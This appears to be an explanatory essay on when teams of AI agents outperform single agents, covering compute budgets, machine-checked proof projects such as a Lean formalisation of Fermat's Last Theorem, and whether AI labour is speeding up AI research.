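Teams of equals without a leader did best on web searches (34.7 per cent) and office tasks (66.4 per cent). Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was almost zero.

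Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One can read the news about a merger while a second reads company filings and a third examines the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and completing the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, although every agent could see both immediately. The agents then used much of their budget telling one another things that a single agent would already have known.

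Errors can spread through a team when nobody checks them. Kim and colleagues gave separate agents an "error amplification" score of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a leader and 1 for single agents. The score is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks the team gets wrong. On average, single agents failed at 53 per cent of tasks and separate agents at 63 per cent, only about 1.2 times as often.

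Teams tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task, and they usually did harm when its success rate was above an estimated threshold of about 45 per cent. A human-level AI might therefore gain little from copies on tasks it already does well, but its owner could give it harder ones. The command-line tasks were one exception to the pattern, because single agents completed only 34 per cent of them, yet a team with a leader did worse.

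*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45 per cent rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. Either one agent handled the whole conversation or a team of three did, in which a leader talked to the customer, another agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team shared a limit on the number of tokens it could write, based on how many the single agent normally used.

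The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. On average, its task completion rate was about 28 percentage points lower. When the token limit was removed in two of the comparisons, the team at best tied, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the leader never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to make about three quarters of the changes exactly as ordered. The result is therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

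Other research in 2026 also favours single agents when the budget is fixed. Yang and Shi cite a study by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent did best or tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest. In another study they cite, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote among five answers from one model, even when the teams cost up to ten times as much.

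Teams look much better when they can use more computation. In 2025, a team of Anthropic's agents beat a single agent by more than 90 per cent in the company's tests of a research tool. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, Anthropic attributed most of the gain to the team's use of more tokens, and such teams used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. This matters to an owner with spare hardware, because a team can process in parallel tokens that a single agent would have to process one after another. But it doesn't show that a team is the best use of a given amount of computation.

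A team can also combine different models. Anthropic had its expensive model Claude Fable 5 plan the work and the cheaper Sonnet 5 carry it out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that this team achieved 96 per cent of Fable 5's performance on a web-search test at 46 per cent of the cost. The saving could pay for more agents, or for more time on the hardest parts.

### When to divide a fixed budget

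Whether to run one agent for longer or several at once depends partly on how quickly extra computation stops helping a single agent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats an agent's performance as proportional to x^β over a limited range, where x is its share of the computation and β measures how much extra computation helps.

A simplified case shows how this choice works. Suppose that each agent's answer contains some useful information and some random error. If the errors are independent, averaging n answers improves the ratio of information to error by √n. With a total budget B, each agent gets B/n, so the quality of the combined answer is proportional to

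√n × (B/n)^β = B^β × n^(½ − β).

Using more agents is better than giving one agent more computation if β is below ½, and worse if β is above ½. For example, giving one agent four times the computation improves its answer by a factor of 1.5 if β is 0.3 and by a factor of 2.6 if β is 0.7. Using four agents instead improves the answer by a factor of 2 in both cases.

However, copies of the same model often make the same mistakes. Averaging or voting can't remove an error that they all share, just as it can't when one model makes repeated attempts. This favours a single agent or a team of different models over a team of copies.

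### Two enormous projects

Copies have been most impressive at rewriting mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Anthropic's first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean took dozens of agents 11 days. It contained 29,500 intermediate theorems and was 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

The agents wrote about six billion tokens, according to Anthropic. One copy writing 100 tokens a second would need almost two years to write that many. That would make the team about 63 times as fast as a single copy, and by Amdahl's law, at most 1.6 per cent of the work could have been impossible to divide among copies. This is only a rough estimate, since a single copy might have avoided some duplicated work, but the agents must have been able to divide up a very large share of the job.

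People did very little of the mathematics during the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. For example, the researcher Tianyi Peng told the agents to finish one important theorem soon.

The agents still depended on much earlier human work. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had found the proof, other mathematicians had written a simplified version, and volunteers had built Mathlib. Peng and collaborators had designed Prove2Me, the platform that kept track of the project after the first attempts failed. The agents were translating a known argument and filling in its details, which is easier to divide among agents than finding a new argument.

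The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure, is much longer. It runs to some 15,000 pages, in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. In a 2024 discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive, one participant thought it would be hopeless to ask people to translate a proof that long, but suggested that AI might soon manage it.

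The company Axiom Math has since used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work about half that length (about 7,654 pages), into 16 million lines of Lean. The company was unsure at first whether this would work, because the results depend so closely on one another. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the staff gave the agents a loose hierarchy but let them find their own tasks. One of the company's Lean experts also taught them at first what good mathematical writing looks like. People therefore had more influence on the style and organisation than on the individual steps.

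### Why machine-checked proof suits teams

A proof divides into statements that depend on one another. Suppose theorem C follows from theorems A and B. Once the agents agree on the exact statements of A and B, one can prove A, another can prove B, and a third can prove that C follows from them, all at the same time. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build Prove2Me, describes a shared tree of such statements that people and agents can work on in parallel.

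The third agent needs to read only the statements of A and B, which may be a few lines long even if their proofs run to thousands. This greatly reduces the communication that held back the chess team and the Minecraft agents. Prove2Me also stored statements and proofs in separate files and described each theorem in ordinary language, so an agent could find and reuse a result without searching through millions of lines.

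Lean rejects a proof that contains a false step, so a mistake in one agent's proof can't spread unnoticed to the others. Work can also still be used when the rest of a project fails. About 7 per cent of the substantive lines in the finished Fermat proof came from the attempts in which the agents had lost track of what they were doing.

Lean doesn't check whether a statement says what its author intended, or whether it is worth trying to prove. Before the Fermat agents tried to prove a statement, other agents therefore usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another had based its plan on a false claim about a family of functions, and the second agent abandoned the plan. Lean can also have bugs. Mereja mentions one that briefly let through a false disproof of a famous conjecture in the summer of 2026. Anthropic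 also ran the Fermat proof through two independent checkers.

Software offers some of the same advantages, because many parts of a program can be tested automatically. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor. Over almost 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. But passing tests is weaker evidence than a checked proof, since a program may still fail in a situation that nobody tested.

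Even in mathematics, some steps have to wait for others. If each of 20 theorems is needed to formulate the next, a thousand agents can't start on all 20 at once. The search for a new proof may involve many such steps, because the agents don't yet know which theorems they will need.

### Does extra AI labour speed up AI research?

If copies of an AI could make AI research much faster, they could help produce a better model, whose copies would then work on the next one. Many arguments for rapid progress to superintelligence depend on this loop. Google DeepMind already uses AI for much of its AI research, but its evidence on whether this speeds up the research is mixed.

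In October 2026, Google reported that AI research as a whole had not sped up significantly. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) says that this judgement relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code. Staff left 7.5 per cent of code changes entirely to agents in April and 11.9 per cent in September, but still had to work on the rest themselves. They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

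Amdahl's law explains how AI can write most of the code without making research much faster. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast. The whole project then goes only 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6 times as fast. If people spend some of the saved time checking the code, the gain is smaller.

In an earlier Google project, an AI system called AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used to train Gemini by 23 per cent. This shortened the training by only about 1 per cent, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. The calculation must have taken up about 5 per cent of the training time.

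The October report doesn't rule out a modest speed-up. From the beginning of April 2026, Google's index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30 per cent faster, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

By the end of November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more confident. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he attributed the recent leap in Gemini's abilities to AI helping to improve its successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* adds that he credited it with the faster pace of development. But he said much of the improvement came from investments made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, and he didn't explain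 how the company was using AI to improve its models.

Both accounts could be true. AI may have become more useful between the October report and the interview, or it may have contributed to several models without yet changing the overall trend. The report is better evidence of the size of the effect because it includes measurements, though a survey of 12 people could easily miss a gradual change. Kavukcuoglu knows more about the company's latest work but has a reason to make its models sound impressive.

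### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If it uses ten times as many copies of an AI and they propose 1,000 good experiments, 900 of those experiments have to wait. The copies can still help by choosing the best 100 or finding mistakes before a run begins, but they can't get the results of the other 900 without running them.

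Yudkowsky compares this situation to astronomy. If astronomers could think twice as fast but had no more telescopes, they would mostly be more frustrated about waiting to use them. He notes that many laboratories close at night, so a shortage of equipment can't be what limits their research, whereas nobody would leave a large telescope idle. By this test, AI research looks more like astronomy, because companies keep their most powerful chips running day and night.

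Yudkowsky thinks human science has progressed at a roughly constant rate for decades despite a great increase in the number of scientists, so adding copies of an AI might not speed up research much either. One explanation is that discoveries have to build on earlier ones, which would also limit copies of an AI. Another is that scientists work in inefficient institutions and are slow to give up old ideas, which might not hold back AIs at all. He favours explanations of the second kind, but admits he is judging most fields from a distance.

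Copies of an AI also use chips that could run experiments instead. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress is proportional to √(thinking × experiments), with each measured by the share of chips it uses.

| Chips used for thinking | Chips used for experiments | Relative rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.30 |

Moving from the first division to the second makes progress 67 per cent faster, but moving from the second to the third cancels that gain. Doubling only the number of copies would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, while doubling the chips for both copies and experiments would make it twice as fast. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra copies add nothing once the chips for experiments are all in use.

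Researchers can sometimes get more from each experiment. They can try an idea on a small model first, although some problems appear only in large ones. According to Playtech, Google DeepMind's Dream-RSI builds simulators from records of AI agents' earlier research. Agents can use these simulators to test thousands of search strategies without repeating every expensive experiment. Extra copies can share this work and spend less time waiting for experiments, but only on questions that can be answered well enough from the old results.
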